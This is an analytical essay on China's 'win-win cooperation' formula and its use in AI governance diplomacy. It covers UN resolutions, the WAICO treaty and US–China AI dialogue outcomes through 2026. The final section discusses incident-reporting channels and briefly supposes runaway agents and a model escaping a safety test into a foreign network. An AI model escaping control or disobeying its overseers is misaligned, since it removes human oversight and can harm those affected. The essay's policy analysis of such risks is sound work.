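# China's "win-win cooperation" formula in AI safety and governance diplomacy

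## What does "win-win cooperation" mean in Chinese diplomacy?

"Win-win cooperation" (合作共赢, *hézuò gòngyíng*) is the principle in Chinese diplomacy that states should seek arrangements that benefit all parties. Chinese officials contrast it with "zero-sum" rivalry, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Xi Jinping put the phrase at the centre of China's stated foreign policy in 2013, his first year as president, and Chinese diplomats have since worked to get it into United Nations texts. China also uses this vocabulary in its diplomacy on artificial intelligence, including in the Global AI Governance Initiative, its 2023 statement of principles for governing AI internationally.

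Governments disagree about what the phrase commits anyone to. Many developing countries have voted for it at the UN. The United States has voted against it, and several American allies have complained that nobody has defined it.

### The words and their translations

*Hézuò* means "cooperation", *gòng* "common" and *yíng* "win". Beijing Review (2023), a Chinese state magazine, distinguishes *gòngyíng* from *shuāngyíng*, a "double win", which suits a profitable deal between two parties. *Gòngyíng* sets no limit on the number of winners.

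*Hézuò* has a looser meaning than the English "cooperation". In the Decoding China Project's *Cooperation* (2025), Marina Rudyak notes that it can refer to nearly any transaction between two or more parties. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, sales of masks and ventilators to France were called "pragmatic cooperation". She also distinguishes UN usage, in which states cooperate to pursue a goal they already share, from Chinese official usage, in which cooperation is a way to discover shared interests that are assumed always to exist. A Chinese official can therefore call for win-win cooperation before anyone has worked out what each side would gain. Rudyak adds that the language of mutual benefit carries an unstated expectation of political return, for instance that countries receiving Chinese aid or loans will withhold recognition from Taiwan or vote with China at the UN.

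Official translators have rendered the phrase and its relatives inconsistently, which makes them hard to follow in English.

| Chinese | Literal sense | Official English versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 合作共赢 | cooperate and win together | "mutually beneficial cooperation" (2012 Party report, 2018 UN resolution); "cooperation and mutual benefit" and "win-win cooperation" (both in Xi's 2013 Moscow speech) |
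| 互利合作 | cooperation that benefits each side | "mutually beneficial cooperation" (2012 Party report) |
| 互利共赢 | benefit each other and win together | "win-win" (2012 Party report, on trade) |
| 人类命运共同体 | mankind's community of common destiny | "community of common destiny" (2012 Party report); "community of shared future" (2018 UN resolution) |

"Mutual benefit" (互利, *hùlì*) is an older and narrower idea than win-win cooperation. It describes an exchange that does each side some good, and "equality and mutual benefit" has been one of China's Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence since the 1950s. Win-win cooperation is supposed to govern relations as a whole. A commentary in Zhejiang Online (2016) treats mutual benefit as only one part of win-win cooperation, alongside equal treatment and shared gains. It illustrates the point with a parable in which people in hell have long ladles and starve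 around a pot of soup because they will not feed one another, while people in heaven use the same ladles to feed one another and grow fat.

All this cooperation is meant to bring about a "community with a shared future for mankind", as officials now usually translate the phrase. In 2018, Yang Jiechi, then China's senior diplomat, called building this community the overall goal of Chinese foreign policy.

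### From Hu Jintao to Xi Jinping

The language predates Xi. In May 2010 Dai Bingguo, a senior official under President Hu Jintao, proposed to the United States a relationship in which countries with different social systems would respect each other and cooperate for mutual benefit. Hu later urged both governments to expand win-win cooperation "in traditional fields", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Out with the New, In with the Old*.

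Hu's report to the Communist Party's congress of November 2012 comes closest to a definition. China Daily (2012) published its foreign-policy chapter, *Continuing to Promote the Noble Cause of Peace and Development of Mankind*, in Chinese and English. Under 合作共赢, a country pursuing its own interests should also accommodate the "legitimate concerns" of others, and its development should help other countries develop. This modest standard does not require every bargain to leave every party better off, and it includes no test for which concerns are legitimate. The same chapter excludes China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", on which Hu promises never to yield to outside pressure. A separate passage uses the related term 互利共赢 for an economic policy of freer trade and investment, opposition to protectionism and help for poorer countries.

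Xi gave the phrase its current prominence on his first foreign trip as president. In *Follow the Trend of the Times and Promote Peace and Development*, a speech to students in Moscow on 23 March 2013, Xi (2013) said that nobody could live in the 21st century with "a zero-sum mentality of the Cold War". He called for a "new type of international relations", which the foreign ministry's English text describes as "featuring cooperation and mutual benefit". The state newspaper China Daily, in *Xi calls for new-type int'l relations* (2013), reported the same line as "with win-win cooperation at the core", which is closer to the Chinese. Xi thus made central a phrase that Hu's report had listed beside equality, mutual trust, inclusiveness and mutual learning. In November 2014 he repeated the idea at a Party conference on foreign affairs and called for it in politics, the economy and culture, as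 well as in security, where states seldom assume that everyone can win.

### The version for the United States

Chinese officials put the phrase last in a three-part formula for relations with the United States: no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation. Foreign Minister Wang Yi (2013) explained each part at the Brookings Institution in *Toward a New Model of Major-Country Relations*. He called avoiding conflict the prerequisite and cited a count of about 15 historical cases of rising powers, 11 of which had ended in confrontation and war. Mutual respect, he said, meant respecting each other's political system and "core interests and concerns". He described win-win cooperation as the only way to realize the vision and said its results should benefit other countries too. He also named things China wanted, including looser American controls on high-technology exports.

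American officials disliked the formula's second element, "mutual respect", more than its third, "win-win cooperation". The Obama administration could not tell whether respecting China's "core interests" meant accepting its sovereignty claims only over Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, or also in the East and South China Seas, and it avoided the formula. When Secretary of State Rex Tillerson repeated it in Beijing in March 2017, ending with "win-win solutions", the Wilson Center's *What Just Happened in Beijing?* said the tactic could not have been well considered. Ely Ratner of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by the Cato Institute, called terms such as "mutual respect" code for American acceptance of a Chinese sphere of influence in Asia.

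The Chinese outlet Huanqiu found this reaction "very surprising". Watching America (2017) published Huanqiu's editorial in English as *Opposing Mutual Respect between China and US Is Classic Zero-Sum Thinking*. The title treats an objection to the wording as proof of zero-sum thinking, which the wording is meant to reject. Chinese diplomats argued similarly at the UN a year later.

### The 2018 vote in the Human Rights Council

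On 23 March 2018 the 47-member UN Human Rights Council adopted a Chinese draft as resolution 37/23. Its English title, *Promoting mutually beneficial cooperation in the field of human rights*, is unremarkable, but the Chinese version, *在人权领域促进合作共赢*, uses Xi's phrase 合作共赢 in the title and throughout. One preambular paragraph brings together "mutual respect", "mutually beneficial cooperation" and a "community of shared future for human beings", in which a Chinese reader would recognise the leadership's foreign-policy programme.

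The operative part makes few demands. It calls on states to promote such cooperation, favours technical assistance at the request of the state concerned, praises the Council's periodic review of every country's record, and orders a study of technical assistance and capacity-building (helping states acquire skills and institutions). The vote was 28 to 1, with 17 abstentions. Supporters included Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland, Rwanda, Peru and the Council's EU members abstained.

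The United States cast the only vote against the text. According to the meeting summary by UN Geneva (2018), the American delegate said that China was trying to weaken the UN human rights system and that the "feel good" language would benefit autocratic states at the expense of their people. China's delegate had asked members to avoid the "zero-sum" game and said China would regret it if any country opposed the text merely because China had proposed it.

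The governments that abstained made narrower complaints. Australia called "mutually beneficial cooperation" and "community of shared future" vague and undefined, and said the draft focused on relations between states instead of the rights of individuals. South Korea said "mutually beneficial cooperation" was not understood in the field of human rights. The EU objected that the draft did not clearly recognise the need to address violations when the country concerned refuses to cooperate. Mexico said the draft did not properly address human rights defenders and civil society, and found some concepts unclear, but voted in favour because it valued international cooperation.

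The resolution's text supports the EU's complaint better than the American one. It reaffirms that human rights are universal and that every state must protect them whatever its political system, and it doesn't forbid the Council to investigate or criticise. But it makes assistance depend on a government's consent and has no provision for governments that decline help. The text can't establish whether China intended to shield autocracies. The adoption itself was also valuable to Beijing. *UN adopts Chinese resolution on rights* (Pan, 2018), a China Daily report, presented it as UN support for the kind of international relations China advocates.

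### When both sides gain and one still refuses

Chinese officials tend to explain resistance to win-win cooperation as zero-sum thinking. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why that explanation is incomplete. In the tables below, states A and B each decide whether to cooperate or hold back. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first.

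| Zero-sum | B cooperates | B holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| **A holds back** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

| Positive-sum | B cooperates | B holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 2, 4 | −1, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in every cell of the first table add up to zero, so no agreement can leave both states better off. In the second table, joint cooperation creates six new units. Xi had this in mind when he told his Moscow audience that "one plus one can be greater than two". As The Open University's *China and the USA* points out, positive-sum is a weaker condition than win-win. If a deal gives one side 5 and the other −1, the total is positive but the second side is worse off.

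Suppose, though, that the deal really is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. These are absolute gains, and on them alone A should accept. A may also care about relative gains, meaning how its own gain compares with its partner's, because B could later turn the extra wealth or power against it. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states think this way because no authority stands above them to enforce promises. In his formula

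U = V − k(W − V)

The value of a deal to a state is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much weight the state gives to the difference between them. If state A gains 2 and its partner B gains 4, the deal is worth 2 − 2k to A. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 1 and A signs. If k is 1, it is worth nothing, and above 1 A refuses a deal that would benefit both. In general, a state that gains less than its partner refuses when k exceeds V/(W − V). Cutting B's gain from 4 to 3 would raise this threshold from 1 to 2, so a more even split can make an agreement possible. B has no reason to refuse the original deal, which is worth 4 + 2k to B.

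A government with a high k may therefore turn down a win-win offer even if it fully believes that both sides would gain. The Huanqiu editorial's charge does not allow for this possibility.

*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) accepted that states are sensitive to gaps in gains but faulted Grieco's use of the idea. Grieco claimed that a state will stay out of an arrangement if its partner gains relatively more, yet his own formula allows many such deals. In Lieshout's example, one state gains 25 and the other 60. If the first state's sensitivity to the gap (k) is 0.7, it values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it joins. Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that Grieco neglected what happens if there is no deal. A state will enter an alliance that benefits its partner far more than itself if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. In Lieshout's illustration,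 a state with k = 1.5 values the deal at −1 but should still sign if refusing would leave it at −3. The same reasoning would apply to a danger from AI that threatened both countries.

Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less so when more states are involved. By that reasoning, win-win cooperation is harder between the United States and China alone than in a UN programme with dozens of participants.

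### When words carry information

Even a state willing to sign has to decide whether to believe its partner. "Cheap talk" is a statement that its speaker can make or break without penalty, and it can still inform when interests largely coincide. In the positive-sum table, A receives 0 from holding back whatever B does, so it has no reason to lie about its plans, and B can take A's promise to cooperate seriously. If A instead received 3 for holding back while B cooperated, it would make the same promise whether it meant it or not, and B would learn nothing. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, makes the general point that private information is not credible when others know that the speaker has an incentive to bluff.

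The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act or commitment that a state would be unlikely to choose if it lacked the intention it professes. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A state sinks costs when it bears the expense up front, as when it mobilises troops. It ties its hands when it ensures that it would suffer later for breaking its word, typically by making a public commitment that its domestic audience would hold it to. A 2023 brief by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the distinction to AI. Investment in AI testing facilities is a sunk cost, while a public promise to test models, or a vote in a multilateral body, can tie a government's hands.

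However often China's leaders repeat "win-win cooperation" in public, the phrase binds China less than a specific commitment would. They give up nothing in advance by saying it, and because it specifies no inspection, limit or deadline, an audience would struggle to tell when China had broken its word.

Any state finds it hard to reassure others, and *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains why a rising state finds it especially hard. Others can punish it while it is weak, so it cooperates whatever its aims, and its good conduct is weak evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Cooperative gestures also tend to leave a state more exposed, which deters honest states from making them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds a similar difficulty for the United States. If advanced AI seemed likely to give overwhelming power, an aggressive government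 could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its promise, and the damage to its reputation would matter little to it.

Yoder adds that observers often cannot tell which issue a cooperative act is about. This is harder still with AI in Chinese, because *ānquán* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", as in *shípǐn ānquán* (food safety) and *liángshi ānquán* (food security). The 2012 Party report uses the word for food supplies, computer networks and the interests of the state. In English, "AI safety" usually means preventing serious harm from accident, misuse or loss of human control. *Réngōng zhìnéng ānquán* can mean that, but it can equally mean protecting data, controlling chatbots' answers to the public or securing the supply of chips. A Chinese pledge to strengthen it might therefore lead to tests for dangerous capabilities or to tighter censorship. A translator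 who writes "safety" or "security" chooses between readings that the original leaves open.

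## What do China's AI initiatives and the UN resolutions say and promise?

China set out its position on governing AI in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 18 October 2023. The Chinese text has eleven clauses and never uses 合作共赢 ("win-win cooperation"). It instead uses 平等互利 ("equality and mutual benefit"), the older phrase from the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence.

### The eleven clauses of 2023

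The phrase appears in the fourth clause, which contains most of the initiative's argument about relations between states. Under this clause, large and small countries alike would be equally entitled to build AI and put it to use, however powerful they are and whatever social system they have. China encourages countries to share knowledge and release technology as open source, so that others can download and modify it. It opposes drawing ideological lines, forming exclusive blocs and "maliciously" obstructing other countries' AI development. It also opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to cut AI supply chains.

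China names no country here, but the wording fits American controls on exports of advanced chips. It also makes mutual benefit more specific than the slogan does, since a country that withholds technology from another may be violating the principle. Whether it is depends largely on the meaning of "maliciously". A government that restricts chip sales because it fears their military use would deny malice, and the clause has no test for distinguishing malicious restrictions from those motivated by security concerns.

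The second clause protects governments from foreign suppliers. Anyone who provides AI to another country should respect its sovereignty, obey its laws, and not use AI to manipulate opinion there or interfere in its "social system". Both Chinese and American exporters would have to comply. A government that censors its own public could also invoke the clause against a foreign chatbot.

Most of the safety content is in the fifth clause. China proposes a system for testing and evaluating AI by level of risk, with different management for different categories. It says developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable, keep AI under human control at all times, and build technology that others can audit, supervise and trace. The clause does not define high risk, specify who would run the tests or set out what happens to a system that fails them. Elsewhere, China urges major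 powers to be prudent about military AI and calls for joint action against its misuse by terrorists. In the last clause, it supports discussions under the UN on creating an international AI governance body, but does not specify what powers the body should have.

The word *ānquán* can mean safety or security, so its frequency is a poor guide to how much of the text concerns AI safety. The preamble uses it for China's general doctrine of international security and, a paragraph later, for a quality of the technology itself, alongside reliability and controllability. Other clauses apply it to society and to personal data. China introduces the whole list of proposals with the words "we advocate" and attaches no deadline, budget or duty to report progress.

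### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, adopted two resolutions on non-military AI in 2024. Its resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, which can create expectations but do not legally bind states.

The United States led the first resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted as resolution 78/265 on 21 March. China introduced the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which became resolution 78/311 on 1 July. The Assembly's record shows that it adopted the Chinese text without a vote. In 2018, by contrast, the United States had cast the only vote against China's resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" in human rights.

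Neither that phrase nor "win-win" appears in the English text of 78/311. The nearest equivalent is a call for partnerships "that bring benefits for all". The resolution also drops most of the initiative's complaints about blocs and supply chains, keeping only a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" and a line in the preamble about actions inconsistent with international law that could hinder AI. Technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can refuse. Where the resolution mentions open-source AI, it also notes the risks. China probably accepted this milder language to reach consensus.

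Eleven of the fifteen operative paragraphs begin with "encourages" or "calls upon". The Assembly encourages developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", which would include China, to offer more training, technical assistance and joint research. It encourages poorer countries to use the help available and to write national AI strategies. UN agencies are to contribute within their existing mandates and resources. The only task with a date goes to the Secretary-General, who must report to the Assembly's eightieth session, without extra funding, on the difficulties developing countries face.

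The American-led text has much more on safety. In it the Assembly encourages states to promote testing and risk mitigation before AI systems are deployed, and ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. The text also covers the physical security of AI systems and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the Assembly asks states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese-led text repeats the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and mentions minimising risks, but has nothing on testing or incidents. Its narrower focus on capacity-building explains part of the difference. But the American resolution also covers capacity-building at some length, including finance and technology transfer, so one document could cover both subjects.

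Neither resolution covers military AI. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted that the Chinese text omits it, and the American text is limited to systems "in the non-military domain". Both therefore exclude the uses of AI that rival powers have most reason to fear from each other.

In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (2024), Carlos Correa says resolution 78/311 calls for robust frameworks against risks such as cyberattacks, but the resolution never mentions cyberattacks. Correa, who directs the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, welcomed the resolution but warned that divergent national interests and unequal resources would make it hard to carry out. He counted over 27 co-sponsors, while *Trends in Global AI Governance*, a Chinese-language report by Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University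 (2026), counts 143 states as co-sponsors or supporters. The figures may differ because states can add their names after a draft is submitted.

In 2025 the Assembly passed another resolution, which set the terms for two new UN bodies, a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies are partial steps towards the UN institution that China had wanted to discuss, but the panel assesses evidence, the dialogue is a forum for exchanging views, and neither is a regulator. A UN advisory body had also recommended a capacity-building network and a global fund, but Yao and colleagues describe the 2025 resolution as establishing only the panel and the dialogue.

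### Where "win-win" reappears

China followed its resolution with the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in 2024 and a Group of Friends at the UN to support the work. In July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a broader programme, the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the state news agency Xinhua (2025). It opens by describing AI as a potential "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao Qian (2026), vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, sees the plan as a move from principles to practical work on skills, technical exchange and standards. She also defends the emphasis on development, arguing that for many poorer countries, uses of AI in health or farming are more immediate than debates about the most advanced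 models.

The win-win vocabulary is much more prominent in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. On 14 July 2026, three days before that year's Shanghai conference, it carried a commentary by Huan Yu Ping (2026) that called for discarding "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games" in favour of 开放共赢, "openness and win-win outcomes". In the commentary, "oil thinking" treats data and computing power as scarce resources to be fenced off, which leads to blockades and zero-sum games. "Water-flow thinking" instead treats AI as a public good that connects countries and produces 互利共赢, mutual benefit and shared winning.

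The metaphor works better for some parts of AI than for others. A published model can be copied indefinitely, but an advanced chip installed in one data centre is unavailable to another, so chips do resemble oil in that respect. The commentary also describes the 2023 initiative in stronger terms than the initiative itself uses. Huan Yu Ping credits China with having opposed the use of AI "as a tool for seeking hegemony", but the text never mentions hegemony.

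### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most substantial institutional step is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement commits WAICO to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" and to AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

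Eight more countries joined within weeks. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. The members include Russia, Georgia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam and Kenya. The United States, India, Japan and the members of the European Union are not on the list. By November China was reporting 38 founding members.

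The organisation's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and create working groups. SESEC lists three priorities: building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards. None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect developers, order tests or penalise a member. The organisation's aims include "safe" AI, and what it does to pursue that aim will depend on the Council, whose leadership was still unsettled when SESEC wrote.

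The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first country to ratify it. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would press ahead with getting WAICO up and running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (Xinhua, 2026). So in late 2026 WAICO had members and a headquarters city but was not yet fully operating. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) presented ratification in under four months as proof of China's commitment. The speed does show commitment to the organisation, but a government that mainly wanted influence over AI rules would have ratified just as quickly.

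| Document | Language of shared gain | Safety content | Binding force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | "Equality and mutual benefit"; no 合作共赢 | Testing by level of risk, human control, auditable systems, talks on a UN body | None; a Chinese proposal |
| Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | "For the benefit of all"; no "win-win" | Testing before deployment, incident reporting, system security, content labels | None; a recommendation |
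| Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | "Benefits for all"; no "win-win" in English | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as a general aim | None on states; one report from the Secretary-General |
| People's Daily commentary (July 2026) | 开放共赢 and 互利共赢, against zero-sum games | General warnings about risk and human control | None; a newspaper article |
| WAICO agreement (July 2026) | "Shared benefits" | Safe and trustworthy AI as an aim | A treaty, for the states that ratify it |

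### What China has delivered

Yao and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the programme, provide the fullest inventory. It mixes government projects with company business, and the two need to be separated.

The Chinese government held its third AI capacity-building workshop in Shanghai in October 2025, for 38 participants from 21 countries. They studied governance, ethics, industrial uses and education, and visited companies and research institutes. With fewer than two people per country, such a course can introduce officials to the subject and to one another, but it cannot train enough people to staff a regulator. China's weather service has reached more countries with its early-warning system, MAZU. By April 2026 the system was running in seven countries, including Pakistan and Solomon Islands, and more than 40 were using a cloud version. China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations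 (ASEAN) have also agreed to work towards an AI safety network that would cover safety evaluation, warnings about model risks, deepfake detection and emergency coordination. The network was still a plan, but it comes closer than anything else in the inventory to the initiative's fifth clause.

Companies account for most of the larger numbers. Huawei has agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people. Tencent has promised more than $150 million for cloud infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, and Alibaba has opened a second data centre in Dubai. These investments may be useful to the host countries, but the companies expect a return on them. In their chapter on China's contribution, Yao and colleagues don't give a total for state funding or say how much computing power China has donated. Without those figures, it is hard to say how far the programme goes beyond what Chinese firms would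 have sold anyway.

Open models can more plausibly be called real aid, whatever their makers' motives. A Ugandan team used Alibaba's Qwen 3 to build Sunflower, which handles 31 Ugandan languages. Singapore's national AI programme, which had previously used Llama from the American company Meta, based a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen. Laos has released a national model trained on Lao text and developed with a joint Chinese–Lao centre.

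Yao and colleagues argue that AI cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, gaining access to platforms or short training courses, because these can leave a country dependent on its supplier. A good part of the cooperation they list does not meet that standard. They concede that some of the projects are not yet proven in operation.

### A public good, or markets and influence

Xiao presents Chinese policy as an effort to turn AI governance from a tool of containment into a way to deliver global public goods. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. An open model comes close, since Uganda's use of Qwen takes nothing from Singapore and Alibaba cannot easily recall copies that others have downloaded. Chinese officials apply the term to the whole programme, though cloud contracts and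 a workshop with 38 places do not fit the definition.

Evidence that China is also seeking influence comes from its supporters as well as its critics. Xinhua's *China-proposed global AI cooperation organization expected to narrow global tech gap* (2025), a commentary in favour of WAICO, calls the proposal "a strategic move to shape how AI is regulated, applied and understood globally" and adds that access to Chinese tools can strengthen political and economic ties. Yao and colleagues write that China and the United States both want to settle their testing systems and compliance rules at home, then promote them abroad and draw other countries into their technology. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will help write its standards or simply adopt Chinese ones.

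Recipient governments have mostly been positive in public. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the 2026 Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). RCC, six of whose members signed the agreement, hopes for rules that also consider countries still building their digital capacity. Tokayev's remarks are weak evidence of what his government thinks in private, because he was a guest at China's conference and China's state news agency reported them. The signatures are stronger evidence, though signing by itself requires little of a government.

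These governments' domestic policies suggest that they want several suppliers and some capacity of their own. Brazil joined WAICO but also plans to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) in AI over four years, partly to gain independence in computing power. The African Union's AI strategy likewise stresses technological sovereignty. Such governments can accept a bargain from which China gains more than they do, because few of them compete with China for leadership in AI. They worry more about being unable to leave. Singapore's programme replaced an American base model with a Chinese one and could presumably switch again. Changing supplier would probably be harder for Cambodia, where a local company uses Huawei's system to run a cloud for government departments and banks.

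## What have US–China talks on AI produced?

By late November 2026, China and the United States had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. American officials report a further agreement on military AI, but it is missing from China's account of the same meeting. Neither government has published definitions or rules for any of these agreements. Chinese officials readily call trade with the United States "win-win", but in talks with Washington about AI they speak mostly of risk and human control.

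### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued separate summaries of the meeting and no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing the technology. They held no second round before President Biden left office.

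Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow commitment does not cover software that detects an incoming attack or advises a commander how to respond, and it gives neither country a way to check on the other. It was probably easy to agree to, since neither government was known to want a machine to decide. But it appeared in both countries' accounts, which has not always been true of outcomes reported from the 2026 talks.

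### Beijing, May 2026

When Xi received President Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026, he called economic and trade ties "mutually beneficial and win-win in nature", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the line a day later and added that competition should stay within limits and not become "a zero-sum game", according to the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

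Neither of China's two main accounts of the Beijing visit mentions AI, although both list fields for more cooperation, from agriculture and health to tourism and law enforcement. If the leaders did agree there to open an AI dialogue, China left it out of both accounts. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September meetings, but does not say which meeting produced it.

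### New York and Washington, September 2026

The detailed work began at trade talks in New York on 20 September between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. They discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats and security officials had run the earlier Geneva meeting separately. Moving AI into the trade talks gave it a regular place on the agenda, but it also left safety to officials who were also bargaining over tariffs.

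The commerce ministry's briefing also contains the closest link between the phrase "win-win cooperation" and AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that spokesman He Yadong said the two sides had followed the principles of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation" in their exchanges on economic and trade issues. He gave tariff cuts, new trade and investment councils and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement as examples, and mentioned the AI dialogue only afterwards. He did not apply "win-win cooperation" to AI himself, though the principle could be read as covering the whole round of talks.

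Xi made the win-win argument about AI, without using the phrase, when he met Trump at the White House on 24 September. He said the two countries compete in AI but have "even more reasons to cooperate", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He also said they should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", prevent misuse together and keep the technology under human control. The remark about guarding against each other could be read as a complaint about export controls. In public that day he called for "healthy" competition, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US*.

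The governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the Chinese list in full.

| Point | White House fact sheet | China's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
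| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Human control of AI | Not in the AI passage | Not in the list |

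The mechanisms in the two lists match, so both governments almost certainly agreed to create them. Neither list includes Xi's point about human control.

The two governments' accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called AI in general "super intelligence", a term researchers usually keep for systems that far exceed human abilities. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference has no practical effect, but it is a reason for care when only one government reports an agreement.

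In the same list, China describes the whole relationship as based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". This formula leaves out win-win cooperation, which ended the version Wang Yi explained in 2013. It is closer to the American language in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China seems to have been willing to leave its own phrase out of a text it wanted Washington to accept.

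### What counts as an incident?

People close to the talks have described the incident channel in at least two ways. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the United States proposed alerts at the New York talks for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Other descriptions focus on loss of control. The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報, 2026) reported Bessent's plans for an emergency hotline and a common view of risks such as runaway agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and stop obeying the people in charge of them. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote about models that escape or get out of control.

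These would cover different events. If a model broke out of a safety test and entered the network of a small foreign company, its developer would have lost control of it, but both governments might see no threat to national security. If criminals instead used a downloaded model to attack a power grid, the attack would threaten national security even though the model did what its users wanted.

Yuyuan Tantian, citing people involved on the Chinese side, said that there had been too little time in September and that the November talks would take up specifics. It suggested that the two sides start with what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen when a government fails to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan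 Tantian that progress might be slow at the federal level and that California could try out cooperation first.

The two governments would find it hardest to agree on what happens when one of them fails to report an accident. Both have a motive to keep quiet, because a report would expose a failure at one of their own companies and perhaps a capability they would rather hide. As long as there is no deadline and no list of reportable events, a promise to report hardly binds either government, because silence would not clearly break it.

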